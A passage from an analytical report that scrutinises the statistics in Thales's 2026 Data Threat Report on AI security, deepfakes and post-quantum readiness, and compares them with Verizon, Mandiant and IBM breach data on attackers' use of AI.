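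Both results can be true, since a hospital may notice strangers trying to trick the chatbot on its website and still regard its cloud storage as the bigger target. "Targeted" also covers failed attempts, and Thales does not say how many of the attacks worked. The categories overlap too, because an attack on an AI application that runs on a cloud service could fall under either heading. The 19% is more useful for judging how much AI has changed the overall pattern of attacks, because that question made respondents compare AI with other targets.

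Thales also points to rising concern about identity. User credentials moved from eighth to fifth place in the list of targets, and identity data from tenth to sixth. But only 100 respondents, or about three percentage points, separate fifth place from tenth in the 2026 list, so a small shift in opinion can move an item several places.

The order also varies between industries. In its defence data sheet, Thales reports that identity systems came first (48%), followed by connected devices (44%) and cloud storage (42%). The order of those three is uncertain because there were only 115 defence respondents.

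### What would count as a deepfake attack or as harm

Thales reports that 59% of respondents had experienced deepfake attacks and 48% had suffered reputational damage from AI-generated misinformation. Almost all (97%) reported at least one kind of harm to their organisation from AI-generated falsehoods. The report's examples are deepfake business email compromise (impersonating a colleague or supplier, usually to obtain money), brand or trademark abuse, harm to key people, reputational damage and hiring fraud.

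Thales does not publish a definition of a deepfake attack, a time period or a minimum level of damage. The hospital's security manager might therefore have any of these in mind:

- A finance clerk joins a video call with a fake director and sends money to a criminal.
- The help desk gets a call from a cloned voice and refuses to reset the password.
- A job applicant uses software to change their face in an online interview.
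- Someone publishes an AI-written article with false claims about the hospital's surgeons.

The first three could count as deepfake attacks, although only the finance clerk lost money. The false article contains no deepfake but could count as reputational damage. Another manager might answer yes because of a well-written fraudulent email that didn't imitate anyone's voice or face. Respondents also have to guess whether AI was involved, so some would blame AI for an ordinary fraud and others would not notice a successful fake.

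The 97% is less surprising for organisations with many employees. If each of 2,000 employees independently had a 1-in-500 chance of causing or suffering such a harm in a year, 98% of organisations of that size would have at least one case. Nearly all organisations could therefore report harm even if incidents were rare for each person and mostly minor. The figure shows how many organisations could think of an example, but not how often incidents happen or how much damage they do.

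Deepfakes also account for only part of the 97%. If both percentages describe the full sample, at least 38% of respondents reported some kind of harm but no deepfake attack. Biometric Update's *Thales warns AI ecosystems could become new insider threat without stronger governance* gives the categories behind the 97%. Steele leaves most of them out and describes the result more broadly, writing that only 3% had no harm from "AI-generated threats". That phrase could include AI-written malware, whereas the February report refers only to false information.

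Steele also calls deepfakes the leading AI-related concern. In the February report, the leading AI concern was ecosystem change.

### Who pays for AI security

The clearest change from the previous year was that dedicated budgets for AI security became more common. Thales reports that 30% of respondents had one, up from 20%, while 53% paid for AI security from existing budgets.

In the 2025 survey, 73% of respondents were investing in security tools made for AI, including 20% who were using newly allocated money. That leaves 53% who were using existing budgets, the same share as in 2026. If the 2026 categories also don't overlap, the total investing in AI security rose from 73% to 83%, and all of the growth was in new or dedicated budgets.

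Steele's figures support this reading. Of the organisations exploring quantum computing (32% of the sample), 89% had invested in AI-specific security, compared with 80% of the "laggards". If the laggards are all the other organisations, 83% of the whole sample had invested.

Thales does not publish the size of the dedicated budgets. The rise was steeper in the defence industry, from 18% to 36%, but the latest figure is based on 115 respondents and would have a margin of error of about nine points even if the sample were random.

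Organisations' sources of AI security tools have hardly changed since 2025. THE Journal reports that 67% had invested in tools from their cloud provider and 63% in tools from an established security company, compared with "more than two-thirds" and "three in five" in 2025. The 2025 figures covered only organisations that were buying AI security tools. If the new figures do too, the 67% would be about 56% of all respondents.

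Respondents may also have prioritized spending on AI security before they were confident in the products. In the 2025 survey, AI security was already the second-highest spending priority, but only 14% named it among the technologies most effective at protecting sensitive data. Network security, identity management and the protection of laptops and other devices each got around 30%. Thales notes that AI security was a new category, so many respondents may have had little experience with it.

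### Older problems in the same answers

The most common cause of a breach in the 2026 survey was misconfiguration or human error, named by 28% of respondents who had had a breach. Such mistakes, like leaving a storage folder open to the internet, can expose data without any use of AI. Misconfiguration or human error was also the leading cause in 2024, at 31%, and according to ANSA's text from that year, it led for the second year running.

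The other causes were attacks on known software flaws (21%) and on previously unknown ones (14%), followed by three kinds of failure in login and access controls (12%, 10% and 9%). Those three total 31%, slightly more than human error, so which cause ranks first depends partly on how 451 Research divided up the list.

Improper classification or handling of data came last, at 7%. This fits poorly with Thales's argument that poor classification is one of the main gaps AI exploits, but poor classification may make a breach worse without causing it. If a hospital misconfigures a server, for example, a respondent would probably blame the misconfiguration, even if better labelling would have kept patient records off that server.

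None of the seven causes mentions AI. If an employee pasted patient records into a public chatbot, the respondent would have to choose human error or improper handling, so the survey can't show how many breaches involved AI. Thales does warn in its press release that automation will make small mistakes spread faster and wider.

Thales calls it a "misalignment" that 63% of respondents ranked nation-state attackers among their three greatest concerns while human error caused more breaches. The two answers can be consistent, because a rare attack by a foreign government could do far more damage than a common mistake. Respondents also chose three of only six options, so each option would have received 50% if they had chosen at random.

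Thales blames part of the problem on the number of security products that organisations use. They have an average of seven tools for protecting and monitoring data, and 77% have five or more. (The report's text also gives this share as 73%, but the bars in the chart add up to 77%.) They already have an average of six tools for securing AI, and 60% have five or more.

If a hospital sets rules for patient data in seven products, an administrator may update six and forget the last, or two products may label the same file differently. According to Rediff, Thales chief executive Patrice Caine argued that attacks increasingly occur in the gaps between security systems, and that organisations should apply one policy everywhere.

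The evidence that fewer tools would mean fewer breaches is weak. In the 2025 report, Thales wrote that complex organisations do not necessarily have more breaches or failed audits, and that simpler systems "are not inherently more secure". A year later, it nevertheless called consolidation "necessary". The share of respondents with five or more key management systems fell from 57% to 46%, which suggests that one kind of tool sprawl was already shrinking.

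Many respondents resist consolidation, and 83% cited a lack of compatibility or capability in the alternatives as a reason. Only 39% were highly confident that they understood the tools they had. Thales considers this a contradiction. That may be true for some organisations, but a team can know that a replacement lacks a function it needs without understanding every feature of its current product.

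### Whether AI creates the strain or exposes it

For the control of data, the survey fits the view that AI mostly exposes weaknesses that organisations already had. They had lost track of data, left much of it unencrypted and made mistakes with cloud settings before many of them used agents. On average they encrypted less in 2021 than they do now. The share that reported a breach in the previous twelve months also fell from 23% in 2021 to 14% in 2025, while generative AI was spreading. (The February 2026 report has no twelve-month figure.)

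The 2025 report contains the best test of whether AI has put heavy new strain on security. 451 Research compared the third of organisations that had gone furthest with generative AI with those at earlier stages, and found little evidence of a difference in breaches, failed audits, login security, data classification or encryption. If AI had already caused such strain, one would expect the early adopters to have had more breaches, unless they had also started with better security. Thales took the result to mean that companies were going ahead with AI without first fixing their security.

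The comparison was made when fewer organisations used agents, so it is weak evidence about agents that can search a whole drive. The 2026 survey did find differences between "AI leaders" and laggards. According to Steele, 36% of leaders knew where all their data was, compared with 28% of laggards, and 43% of leaders could classify all of it, compared with 35% of laggards.

The gap is partly due to the definition of a leader, which required organisations to have invested in AI-specific security and to consider themselves ahead of their peers in adopting AI. Organisations that spend on one kind of security probably spend on others, so the gap does not show that adopting AI improves control of data, or that good control makes adoption easier. Even among the leaders, 64% did not know where all their data was.

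AI has also created new problems. AI applications give attackers more targets, and generative AI has made convincing voice clones much easier to make. Connecting agents to company systems creates more accounts and secrets to protect, and the six AI security tools at the average organisation add to the sprawl that Thales complains about. The survey is better evidence that these problems exist than of how large they are, because its questions about attacks and harm do not distinguish a failed attempt from a serious loss.

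### How the publicity changed the findings

Thales's publicity attaches several of the survey's numbers to different claims from those in the February report:

| Number | In the publicity | In the February report |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | Share of sensitive cloud data that is unencrypted | Share that is encrypted |
| 61% | Call AI their top data security risk | Say attackers are targeting their AI applications |
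| 70% | Rank AI as their top data security risk | Choose rapid ecosystem change as a leading AI risk |
| 53% | Depend on traditional security programmes | Pay for AI security from existing budgets |
| 30% | Had a significant increase in AI security budgets | Have a dedicated AI security budget |

The encryption error makes the situation look better than respondents reported. If organisations encrypt 47% of their sensitive cloud data on average, they leave 53% unencrypted. Thales made the mistake in its February press release, and Lichtenberg (2026) repeated it the same day in Fortune, in *Nearly two-thirds of companies have lost track of their data*. Help Net Security reported the figure correctly a week later. Biometric Update got it right in its article on the insider threat but repeated the mistake in *Thales launches Luna 8*.

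Two versions of Thales's press release give different figures for the claim about the top risk. The Business Wire version has 70% in the headline and 61% in the text, while the version on Thales's site has 70% in both. Lichtenberg used 61%, so Thales may have changed the text after sending it out. Both numbers appear on the same page of the February report, so they would be easy to mix up.

Replacing 61% with 70% did not correct the claim, because neither figure shows how many respondents consider AI their top data security risk. Those who chose ecosystem change were picking from a list of AI risks, not comparing AI with threats outside the list, such as ransomware or careless employees.

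The press release changes the 53% finding into a claim about what the money buys. Thales writes that these organisations depend on security programmes built mainly for human users. But an existing budget can pay for a new product, and the 2025 report describes organisations that were buying AI-specific tools with existing money. Lichtenberg repeated the press release's version too.

Thales later described the 30% differently. Its web page for the July edition says that these respondents' AI security budgets "increased significantly", and Steele and THE Journal use similar wording. That differs from having a dedicated budget, because a company can set up its first dedicated budget with a small sum or double its AI security spending without having a separate budget.

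Neither the July web page nor Steele's post includes the survey question. Someone probably reworded the February result, although 451 Research could have asked separately about budget increases and got 30% again. In the February report's introduction, Thales describes the rise from 20% to 30% in the proportion of respondents with new AI budgets as a "50% year-over-year increase", which a hurried reader could mistake for an increase in the budgets themselves.

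## What respondents said about quantum computing and its link with AI

When 451 Research asked about the security risks of quantum computing, 61% of respondents chose "harvest now, decrypt later" (HNDL), the most common answer. Thales ranks the future compromise of encryption second in its February report but does not give the percentage. The order was different the previous year, when 63% were concerned about future encryption compromise, 61% about key distribution and 58% about HNDL (Thales, 2025).

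Thales takes the new order as a sign that concerns about quantum computing "have matured" and that respondents understand the risks better. A rise of three points is weak evidence for this, because it is barely more than chance would produce between two random samples of this size. HNDL had also led in the 2024 edition, at 68%, when Thales (2024) called it the "leading interest". If the questions were comparable, HNDL fell from first place to third and returned to first within two years, and fewer respondents chose it in 2026 than in 2024.

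The options also overlap. "Future encryption compromise" covers an attacker breaking the hospital's public-key encryption, and "key distribution" covers the resulting exposure of the AES key. HNDL is the same attack on traffic recorded years earlier. A security manager could therefore choose a different option each year without changing their view of the danger.

Respondents could evidently choose more than one risk, since the three percentages from 2025 add up to 182%. HNDL was the most common answer. 61% of respondents named it as a concern, but some of them may have worried more about something else. The web page for the July edition says instead that 61% "regarded it the top concern", and Steele repeats this claim in the questions and answers at the end of her post.

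Defence companies keep secrets for decades, but their respondents were not measurably more likely to choose HNDL. Thales's defence data sheet puts the figure at 58%, which, with only 115 respondents, can't be distinguished from the 61% for the whole survey. Thales publishes no answers about how long respondents' data has to stay secret, so readers can't check whether those who chose HNDL had the most to lose from it. HNDL adds no risk for files stored without encryption, because a thief can read them immediately. On average, organisations left more than half of their sensitive cloud data unencrypted.

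### Forging signatures

Thales connects the second concern, encryption compromise, with "harvest now, forge later", in which an attacker derives a private key and forges its owner's signature. "Harvest" is slightly misleading, because the attacker needs only the public key, which anyone can get from a certificate.

Documents that people rely on for a long time pose a particular problem. Suppose the hospital keeps digitally signed consent forms for thirty years. After Q-Day, someone could forge a form dated 2026 whose signature passes every check, and a court could not tell from the signature alone whether the patient had agreed. The hospital can prevent this by adding a post-quantum signature and a trustworthy date to its old forms while the original signatures are still reliable.

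Thales adds that forged data would be a particular problem for AI. An agent that accepts laboratory results because they carry the laboratory's signature would accept forged results too, and a company that trains a model on signed records could train it on false ones. The warning is reasonable, but it comes from Thales, not the respondents. The February report has no percentage for forgery, and Thales doesn't say whether 451 Research asked about it separately.

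### "Are prototyping" and "plan to prototype"

The main result on preparation is that 59% of respondents, or about 1,840 people, named prototyping and evaluating post-quantum cryptography (PQC). Thales has published at least three versions of what they meant by it:

| Where | What the 59% are doing |
|---|---|
| February report, key findings; August launch of Luna 8 | They "are prototyping and evaluating" PQC |
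| Steele's post in July | They plan to prototype or evaluate it within 18 to 24 months |
| Web page for the July edition | They regard it as their "top path" to becoming quantum safe |

The body of the February report supports Steele's version. In it, Thales writes that the answers concern security measures planned for the next 18 to 24 months. A bank that has run PQC on test servers since 2024 could choose this option, and so could a hospital that hopes to read its suppliers' documentation next year. The 59% therefore includes organisations that had not started. THE Journal correctly reported the figure as a plan in October, but Thales had used the present tense when it introduced Luna 8 in August.

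"Top path" is doubtful for the same reason as "top concern". *AI, Quantum and the Evolving Threat Landscape* (Ksheerabdhi, 2025), a blog post on the 2025 edition, lists four answers to what seems to be the same question: prototyping or evaluating PQC (57%), assessing current encryption strategies (48%), improving crypto-agility (45%), and leaving the work to telecoms or cloud providers (33%). These total 183%, so respondents were choosing several measures rather than a single favourite.

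Thales describes the 59% as a "slight uptick", but its 2025 press release put the share at 60%, which would make the change a slight fall. The 60% is probably rounded. The *2025 Data Threat Report* (2025) gives the share as "three out of five", and the press release also rounds Ksheerabdhi's 48% for another answer to "half". If the exact figure was Ksheerabdhi's 57%, the share rose by two points. But a change of that size could be due to chance even with random samples, so the survey shows no clear movement in either direction.

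Evaluation is also an early stage of the work. The hospital might set up a test copy of its connection to the cloud service, using ML-KEM to agree on keys, and check that its older network equipment can handle the larger messages. The test would be useful, but the real connection would still use the old method, so anyone recording its traffic could decrypt it later with a powerful enough quantum computer.

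While 59% of respondents planned to test post-quantum cryptography (PQC) within two years, 41% apparently did not. The survey's published results don't show how many of that 41% were worried about "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks, but the totals imply that between 2% and 41% of all respondents named these attacks as a concern without planning to test PQC in that time.

### How organisations rated their own progress

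According to the February report, 32% of respondents had identified projects for quantum computing or begun to experiment with it. This figure measures interest in using quantum computers and is weak evidence of protection against them, because the two need different equipment and often different staff. A bank might rent time on a quantum computer to study investment portfolios without changing its encryption, while the hospital needs PQC even if it never uses a quantum computer. Thales nevertheless lists the 32% on the July page under the heading "Quantum risks are impacting security today".

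451 Research seems to have asked only organisations with this interest about PQC. The chart on progress covers the 2,140 organisations (69% of the sample) that were "surveying, exploring or experimenting with quantum computing". That is more than twice the 32%, so most of them must have been at an earlier stage, such as reading about possible uses. The chart leaves out the other 980 organisations, although they will also have to replace their encryption.

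The 2,140 rated themselves against their own objectives in five areas:

| Area | What it involves | Ahead | On track | Behind | Unsure or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise key management | Creating, storing and replacing keys across the organisation | 20% | 38% | 31% | 11% |
| Public key infrastructure | The authorities and certificates that vouch for public keys | 18% | 48% | 21% | 12% |
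| Code signing | Signatures that prove who issued a piece of software | 15% | 41% | 28% | 17% |
| Certificate life-cycle management | Issuing, renewing and cancelling certificates | 13% | 40% | 31% | 16% |
| Interoperation with broader ecosystems | Making the new methods work with partners, suppliers and customers | 9% | 30% | 34% | 27% |

In four of the five areas, more than half of respondents said they were on track or ahead, but each organisation was judging itself against its own target. A hospital that planned only to list its certificates in 2026 and a bank that planned to convert half its systems would both be on track if they had done so. The chart doesn't distinguish between them, and an organisation could accurately report being on track after doing little or nothing.

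These percentages also leave out 980 respondents. Public key infrastructure has the best result, with 66% on track or ahead, but that is about 1,410 people, or 45% of everyone in the survey. The equivalent for key management is 40%. The true shares could be higher, since some of those left out may also have made progress, though organisations with no interest in quantum computing seem unlikely to be the most advanced in preparing for it.

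Thales singles out certificate management as the "more concerning" area because of a deadline unrelated to quantum computers. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, will cut the maximum life of website certificates to 47 days by 2029. Organisations will then have to replace each certificate almost eight times a year. A hospital with 500 certificates would need about 3,900 replacements a year, too many to do by hand. Thales suggests introducing PQC at the same time, which makes sense because software that replaces certificates automatically every few weeks could also install post-quantum ones, once browsers and issuers support them.

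Interoperation was the weakest area in the chart. Only 39% were on track or ahead with it, and over a quarter were unsure or thought the question didn't apply. Thales's discussion of the chart doesn't mention it. It may be the hardest of the five areas to fix, because no organisation can do it alone. When two machines agree on a secret key, both have to support the same method. The hospital could install ML-KEM everywhere and still have to use elliptic curves whenever it exchanged records with a laboratory that hadn't installed it.

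### Where the 98% probably comes from

The 98% figure that led the October coverage is the hardest to interpret. In the July page's headline, 98% of respondents "are concerned about" the impact of quantum computing and AI on each other, while in its key findings 98% "are considering" it. Steele and THE Journal use the milder version. Neither the July page nor Steele's post includes the question that respondents answered.

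The February report doesn't include the 98% figure, but it gives results for a related question from 451 Research, which asked where respondents expected quantum computing to have its greatest impact on AI. The most common answers were improvements in machine learning, such as better classification (57%), advanced simulation (54%) and concurrent data processing (49%). The July page repeats the first two directly below the 98% figure, as ways in which quantum computing "will help improve AI".

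The 98% is probably everyone who ticked at least one answer to that question, with the other 2% choosing "none" or "don't know". This is an inference, and 451 Research may have asked a separate question. If it is right, the figure means much less than it seems to, because people can tick boxes on a list of possible effects without having thought about the subject before. If the list had six effects and respondents tossed a coin for each one, more than 98% of them would tick at least one.

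"Concerned" would then be wrong, because all three published answers are benefits. A respondent who expected quantum computers to improve medical image recognition would count as worried about the technology. "Each other" would also be wrong, because the question in the February report covers only the effect of quantum computing on AI. The more pressing security issue is in the other direction. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) covers one example, the theoretical attack that Claude found on the new post-quantum standards.

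There is another reason to doubt that 98% of organisations were seriously considering quantum computing's effects on AI. If 980 of the 3,120 were not even surveying or exploring quantum computing, at least 900 respondents were supposedly weighing those effects while their organisations paid the technology no attention. These respondents may have had personal opinions about it. But Steele uses the figure to argue that "the conversation has already moved past" treating the two technologies in isolation, and choosing an answer in a survey is weak evidence that organisations are discussing them together.

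### Will quantum computing improve machine learning?

The 57% who expected quantum computing to improve machine learning were predicting something that had not yet happened. *Quantum AI*, a guide from the specialist site PostQuantum, notes that quantum methods have yet to show an advantage over ordinary AI on real-world data.

One difficulty is loading the data. In principle, 20 qubits can hold an X-ray of about a million pixels, because their joint state is described by 2^20 numbers, one for each pixel. But setting those numbers for an arbitrary image takes roughly a million operations, and an ordinary computer could have started analysing the image in that time. Reading out the answer is also difficult, because measuring the 20 qubits gives only 20 bits and destroys the state, so the machine has to load the image again before each further measurement.

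Quantum models can also be hard to train. Training changes a model in small steps that reduce its errors, and finding the direction of each step requires measuring the slope of the error. In many of the quantum circuits that researchers have tried, the slope shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits n grows. If its typical size is 2^(−n/2), the machine needs about 2^n runs to distinguish it from random noise. With 50 qubits, measuring a single slope would take about 10^15 runs, or some 36 years at a million runs a second. Some designs avoid the problem, but they are often simple enough for an ordinary computer to imitate.

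Quantum computers could still offer an advantage. Theorists have constructed classification problems whose patterns depend on the kind of arithmetic that protects public keys. A quantum computer could find these patterns using Shor's method, while an ordinary computer could not distinguish them from noise, assuming the arithmetic is as hard as cryptographers believe. But there is no known reason to think that X-rays or customer records contain such patterns.

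The physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who founded Google's quantum computing laboratory, are far more optimistic. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), they argue that future advanced AI systems will use quantum computers for some of their calculations. They expect benefits including extremely precise sensors and realistic simulations of complex natural phenomena. Their forecast is about machines that don't exist yet, so it doesn't conflict with PostQuantum's account of results so far.

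Simulation, which 54% of respondents chose, is also the use with the strongest case for quantum computing. Describing 50 interacting quantum particles with two states each can take 2^50 numbers, about a million billion, but a quantum computer can represent the particles with 50 reliable qubits. AI models could then learn from the results, for instance to predict how a new material will behave. This would matter much more to the pharmaceutical companies in the survey than to the retailers.

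The 49% of respondents who chose "concurrent data processing" may share a common misunderstanding. A quantum computer can act on many values at once, but a measurement returns only one result. Shor's algorithm overcomes this limit only because the problem it solves has the right structure. Nobody knows how to do the same for most everyday work on a company's data, so a quantum computer is not a faster version of the servers companies already have.

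Many organisations nevertheless expect to benefit soon, although how many is unclear. The July page and Steele's post both cite 451 Research's separate quantum study. According to the page, 47% of enterprises believe they will get material value from quantum computing in one to three years, and another 28% in three to five. Steele's post puts the one-to-three-year figure at 36%. Both give 52% for competitive advantage as the main attraction, so they appear to draw on the same results. One of the one-to-three-year figures may be a mistake, or they may describe different groups of respondents.

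### Leaders and laggards

Thales also compares leaders with laggards as evidence for a link between AI and quantum computing. The AI leaders are again the organisations that had invested in AI security and rated themselves ahead of their peers. Steele defines quantum leaders as those experimenting with quantum computing or surveying opportunities for it. She does not define the laggards or give the size of any group.

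| | Leaders | Laggards |
|---|---|---|
| *AI leaders and laggards* | | |
| Know where all their data is | 36% | 28% |
| Can classify all their data | 43% | 35% |
| Experimenting with or surveying quantum projects | 33% | 22% |
| *Quantum leaders and laggards* | | |
| Have invested in AI-specific security | 89% | 80% |

Steele concludes that organisations with stronger data security "appear better positioned to adapt to both technological shifts". The last two rows are probably closer to one piece of evidence than two, although she presents them as a relationship that holds in both directions.

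Take 1,000 organisations in the survey's proportions, and assume that the quantum laggards are all those that are not quantum leaders. The last row of the table then implies these numbers:

| | Invested in AI security | Had not invested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum leaders | 285 | 35 | 320 |
| Everyone else | 544 | 136 | 680 |
| Total | 829 | 171 | 1,000 |

Of the organisations that had invested in AI security, 34% were quantum leaders (285 of 829), compared with about 21% of those that had not (35 of 171). Those shares are almost the same as the 33% and 22% that Steele reports for AI leaders and laggards. An AI leader must have invested in AI security by definition, so the gap in quantum projects between AI leaders and laggards may reflect little more than the same link between quantum leadership and investment in AI security.

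The result for the whole sample also casts some doubt on the idea that progress with AI and progress with quantum computing go together. Overall, 32% were quantum leaders, compared with 33% of AI leaders and 22% of AI laggards. For the overall figure to be so close to that for AI leaders, either the laggards must be a small group or the organisations in the middle must be more likely than AI leaders to be quantum leaders, in which case the share doesn't rise steadily from laggards to leaders.

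Even a solid association would not show what caused it. One obvious possible cause is budget size. Suppose half of all organisations have large technology budgets, and 48% of these pursue quantum projects while 95% invest in AI security. In the other half, the shares are 16% and 70%, and within each half the two decisions are unrelated. Among all the organisations with quantum projects, 89% would still have invested in AI security, compared with 80% of the rest. These match the published figures, even though neither activity influences the other in this example.

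Optimism could have a similar effect. Respondents count as AI leaders partly because they rate their own organisation above its peers, and people who do that may also be more inclined to say it knows where all its data is. 451 Research collected all the answers at the same time, so they cannot show whether good data security came before or after the other achievements, or whether both grew with the same budget.

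Steele defines a quantum leader as an organisation interested in using quantum computers. Such an organisation may have done nothing about its encryption, so the comparison doesn't really measure readiness for Q-Day either. Knowing where its data is quite plausibly helps an organisation replace the encryption that protects it, since it has to find the data and the keys first. Thales could at least look for an association in the answers it already has, by comparing progress on PQC between organisations that know where all their data is and those that don't, but it has not published that comparison. To find out whether one leads to the other, 451 Research would have to follow the same organisations for several years.

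## AI in recorded attacks and in controlled tests

Respondents to the Thales survey reported what they believed had happened to their organisations. Three other annual reports are based on known breaches, so they are a useful check on the survey, although their methods of collecting cases differ widely.

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the American telecoms company Verizon, has the broadest collection of security incidents. Almost a hundred contributors, including law enforcement agencies, forensics firms and insurance brokers, supplied anonymised records of more than 31,000 incidents from roughly the year to November 2025. More than 22,000 of these were breaches, which Verizon defines as incidents in which data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised.

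Mandiant, a Google company, investigates break-ins for clients. Its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) covers the targeted attacks its consultants investigated during 2025. Organisations tend to call in such a firm when an attack is serious, so its cases probably include few minor leaks.

The IBM-sponsored *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (IBM, 2026) is based on a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), the findings come from interviews, so, like Thales's figures, they depend on what people inside an organisation know and are willing to say. Because every organisation studied had been breached, the results can't show how common breaches are.

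| | Verizon | Mandiant | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of cases | Records from almost 100 contributors | Its own investigations | Interviews at 602 breached organisations |
| Most common way in | Software flaws (31%) | Software flaws (32%) | Phishing |
| Role of attackers' AI | Describes how attackers use it, with no share of breaches in the key findings | Does not regard AI as the direct cause of 2025's breaches | Involved in one in four malicious breaches |
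| Measure of time | 43 days to fix a critical flaw (median) | 14 days to discover an intruder (median) | 247 days to find and contain a breach (average) |

All three companies sell security services, so they have the same kind of commercial interest in the subject as Thales.

### Human error and stolen passwords

Respondents to the Thales survey most often blamed human error for breaches (28%), while Verizon and Mandiant ranked attacks on software flaws first, at 31% and 32%. However, Thales lists known and previously unknown software flaws separately, and together they add up to 35%, which is more than human error and not far from the other two reports' figures.

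The share of breaches attributed to human error depends on how it is defined. Verizon classifies 8% of its cases as miscellaneous errors, such as misconfigured systems. Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, reports that IBM attributes 23% of breaches to human error, 55% to malicious attacks and 22% to IT failures. Verizon also finds a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but that category includes employees whom an attacker tricked. If a nurse types her password into a fake login page, one analyst might record a human error and another a phishing attack. Verizon's 31% for software flaws is calculated without breaches that began with a staff error or an insider's misuse of access, which makes the share look somewhat larger.

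The evidence on stolen passwords is mixed. In the survey, 67% of a selected group of 988 respondents saw credential theft increasing. But attackers first got in with stolen credentials in only 13% of the breaches Verizon recorded, and for the first time in the report's 19 years, credentials were not the most common way in. Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall is due to Verizon now counting pretexting separately. Pretexting means inventing a story to win someone's trust, such as by posing as a senior doctor on the phone. In Mandiant's cases the share was 9%, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a news summary.

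Attackers also use passwords after they are inside. *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, from the Center for Internet Security, reports that 39% of the breaches Verizon studied involved credential abuse at some stage. An intruder might enter a hospital's network through an unpatched web server, find an administrator's password there and use it to open the patient database. Verizon would list the software flaw as the way in, while the hospital's security manager might well remember the stolen password. The survey respondents' concern about credentials is therefore reasonable, though the records don't confirm that credential theft is rising.

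### Attackers who used AI

The clearest figure for AI in attacks comes from IBM, which found that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled". That is a 56% increase, which implies a share of about 16% the year before. Malicious attacks made up 55% of all breaches, so attackers used AI in about 14% of the total, or in breaches at roughly 80 of the 602 organisations.

Mandiant's investigators have a different impression. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026), who runs the company's consulting business, writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that most successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures. Kutscher does describe attackers using AI. Some malware sent questions to a language model while running, and one password-stealing program looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's computer and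 had them search for useful files.

The two companies may be describing the same attacks. If a criminal asks a chatbot to write a script and uses it on a server a hospital forgot to update, IBM could count the breach as AI-enabled, while Mandiant would say the missing update caused it. IBM's respondents, like Thales's, may have had to guess whether attackers had used AI, so the 56% increase could partly reflect greater awareness of AI.

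IBM also reports that AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, about $1 million more than the average breach. It attributes the difference to the speed and scale that AI gives attackers. The victims' industries could also explain some of it, because financial services and energy companies had the highest concentration of these attacks, and the average breach in financial services cost $6.3 million with or without AI.

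In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the AI company Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% had used Anthropic's Claude models to develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, which is harder because attackers have to react to whatever they find there.

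Verizon's own report, which included some of this work, found that most AI-assisted malware used well-known methods, with a median of 55 existing malicious programs already using them. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known example. In 2025, then, AI mainly helped attackers use familiar methods that defenders already had some protection against. These attacks can still strain an organisation if more people become able to carry them out or if each attacker can try more often.

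Anthropic saw signs of a shift during the year, as the share of banned accounts that it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They chose accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the activity, and they devised the risk score themselves. The data exclude attackers who used other companies' models or whom Anthropic did not detect.

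### AI systems as targets and as leaks

More than 20% of the organisations in IBM's study reported a breach of an AI model or application. A much larger share of Thales respondents, 61%, said attackers were targeting their AI applications, which does not necessarily mean those applications were breached.

The most common causes were ordinary security problems. Connected software, such as plug-ins and the interfaces that link programs, and badly configured cloud services each accounted for 27%. If an attacker gets into the hospital's discharge-letter agent through a faulty plug-in, the hospital has an AI breach that better software maintenance might have prevented.

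In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), Limor Kessem reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of the organisations studied used such controls on their models and data. If the two questions applied the same standard, about 31% of organisations without controls had an AI breach, compared with 4% of those with them. The controls may not explain all of this difference, because people who have just had a breach are likely to judge their old controls harshly, and organisations with good AI controls probably have better security in general.

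Employees can also expose data by giving it to an AI service. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly used AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reached AI services through accounts their employer did not control. Such "shadow AI" was the third most common careless act by insiders that companies' data-loss software detected. Employees submitted source code more often than any other material.

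Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), the press release for the report, presents the 45% as the share of employees using unapproved AI, but in the report the figure covers both approved and unapproved use.

IBM also found that shadow AI's share of security incidents more than doubled in a year to 43%, according to TechCentral.ie. These results support the survey's general concern about AI and sensitive data and suggest that the problem is growing. But an employee pasting a document into a chatbot is a different problem from an agent searching a whole shared drive, as the hospital's did.

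### Deepfakes that led to a breach

Nearly half of the AI-enabled attacks in IBM's study used deepfake impersonation. If each of the 602 organisations had one breach, about 40 of them, or 7%, had a breach that involved deepfakes. In the Thales survey, 59% of respondents reported deepfake attacks.

Failed attempts, such as the cloned-voice call that the help desk refused, could account for most of the gap. IBM studied data breaches, so its figure would also leave out some successful frauds. When the finance clerk sends money to a fake director, for example, the hospital loses money but no patient records. The 7% is therefore a rough guide to how often deepfakes lead to stolen data among organisations that had a breach, but it doesn't measure how many organisations have lost money to them.

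Other records show that attacks by phone are becoming more important. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks someone into giving access, began 11% of Mandiant's cases and was the second most common way in. Email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in a year. Verizon found that in practice attacks companies run on their own staff, voice and text messages had a typical success rate 40% higher than email.

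Criminals don't need AI for this. A persuasive person can phone a help desk in their own voice, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) names groups known for doing so. Even if every caller in Mandiant's voice-phishing cases had used a cloned voice, those calls would have started only about one in nine break-ins. The survey's finding that 59% of organisations have encountered some form of deepfake is believable, but these records give no reason to think that most of those organisations suffered serious harm.

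### How much time defenders have

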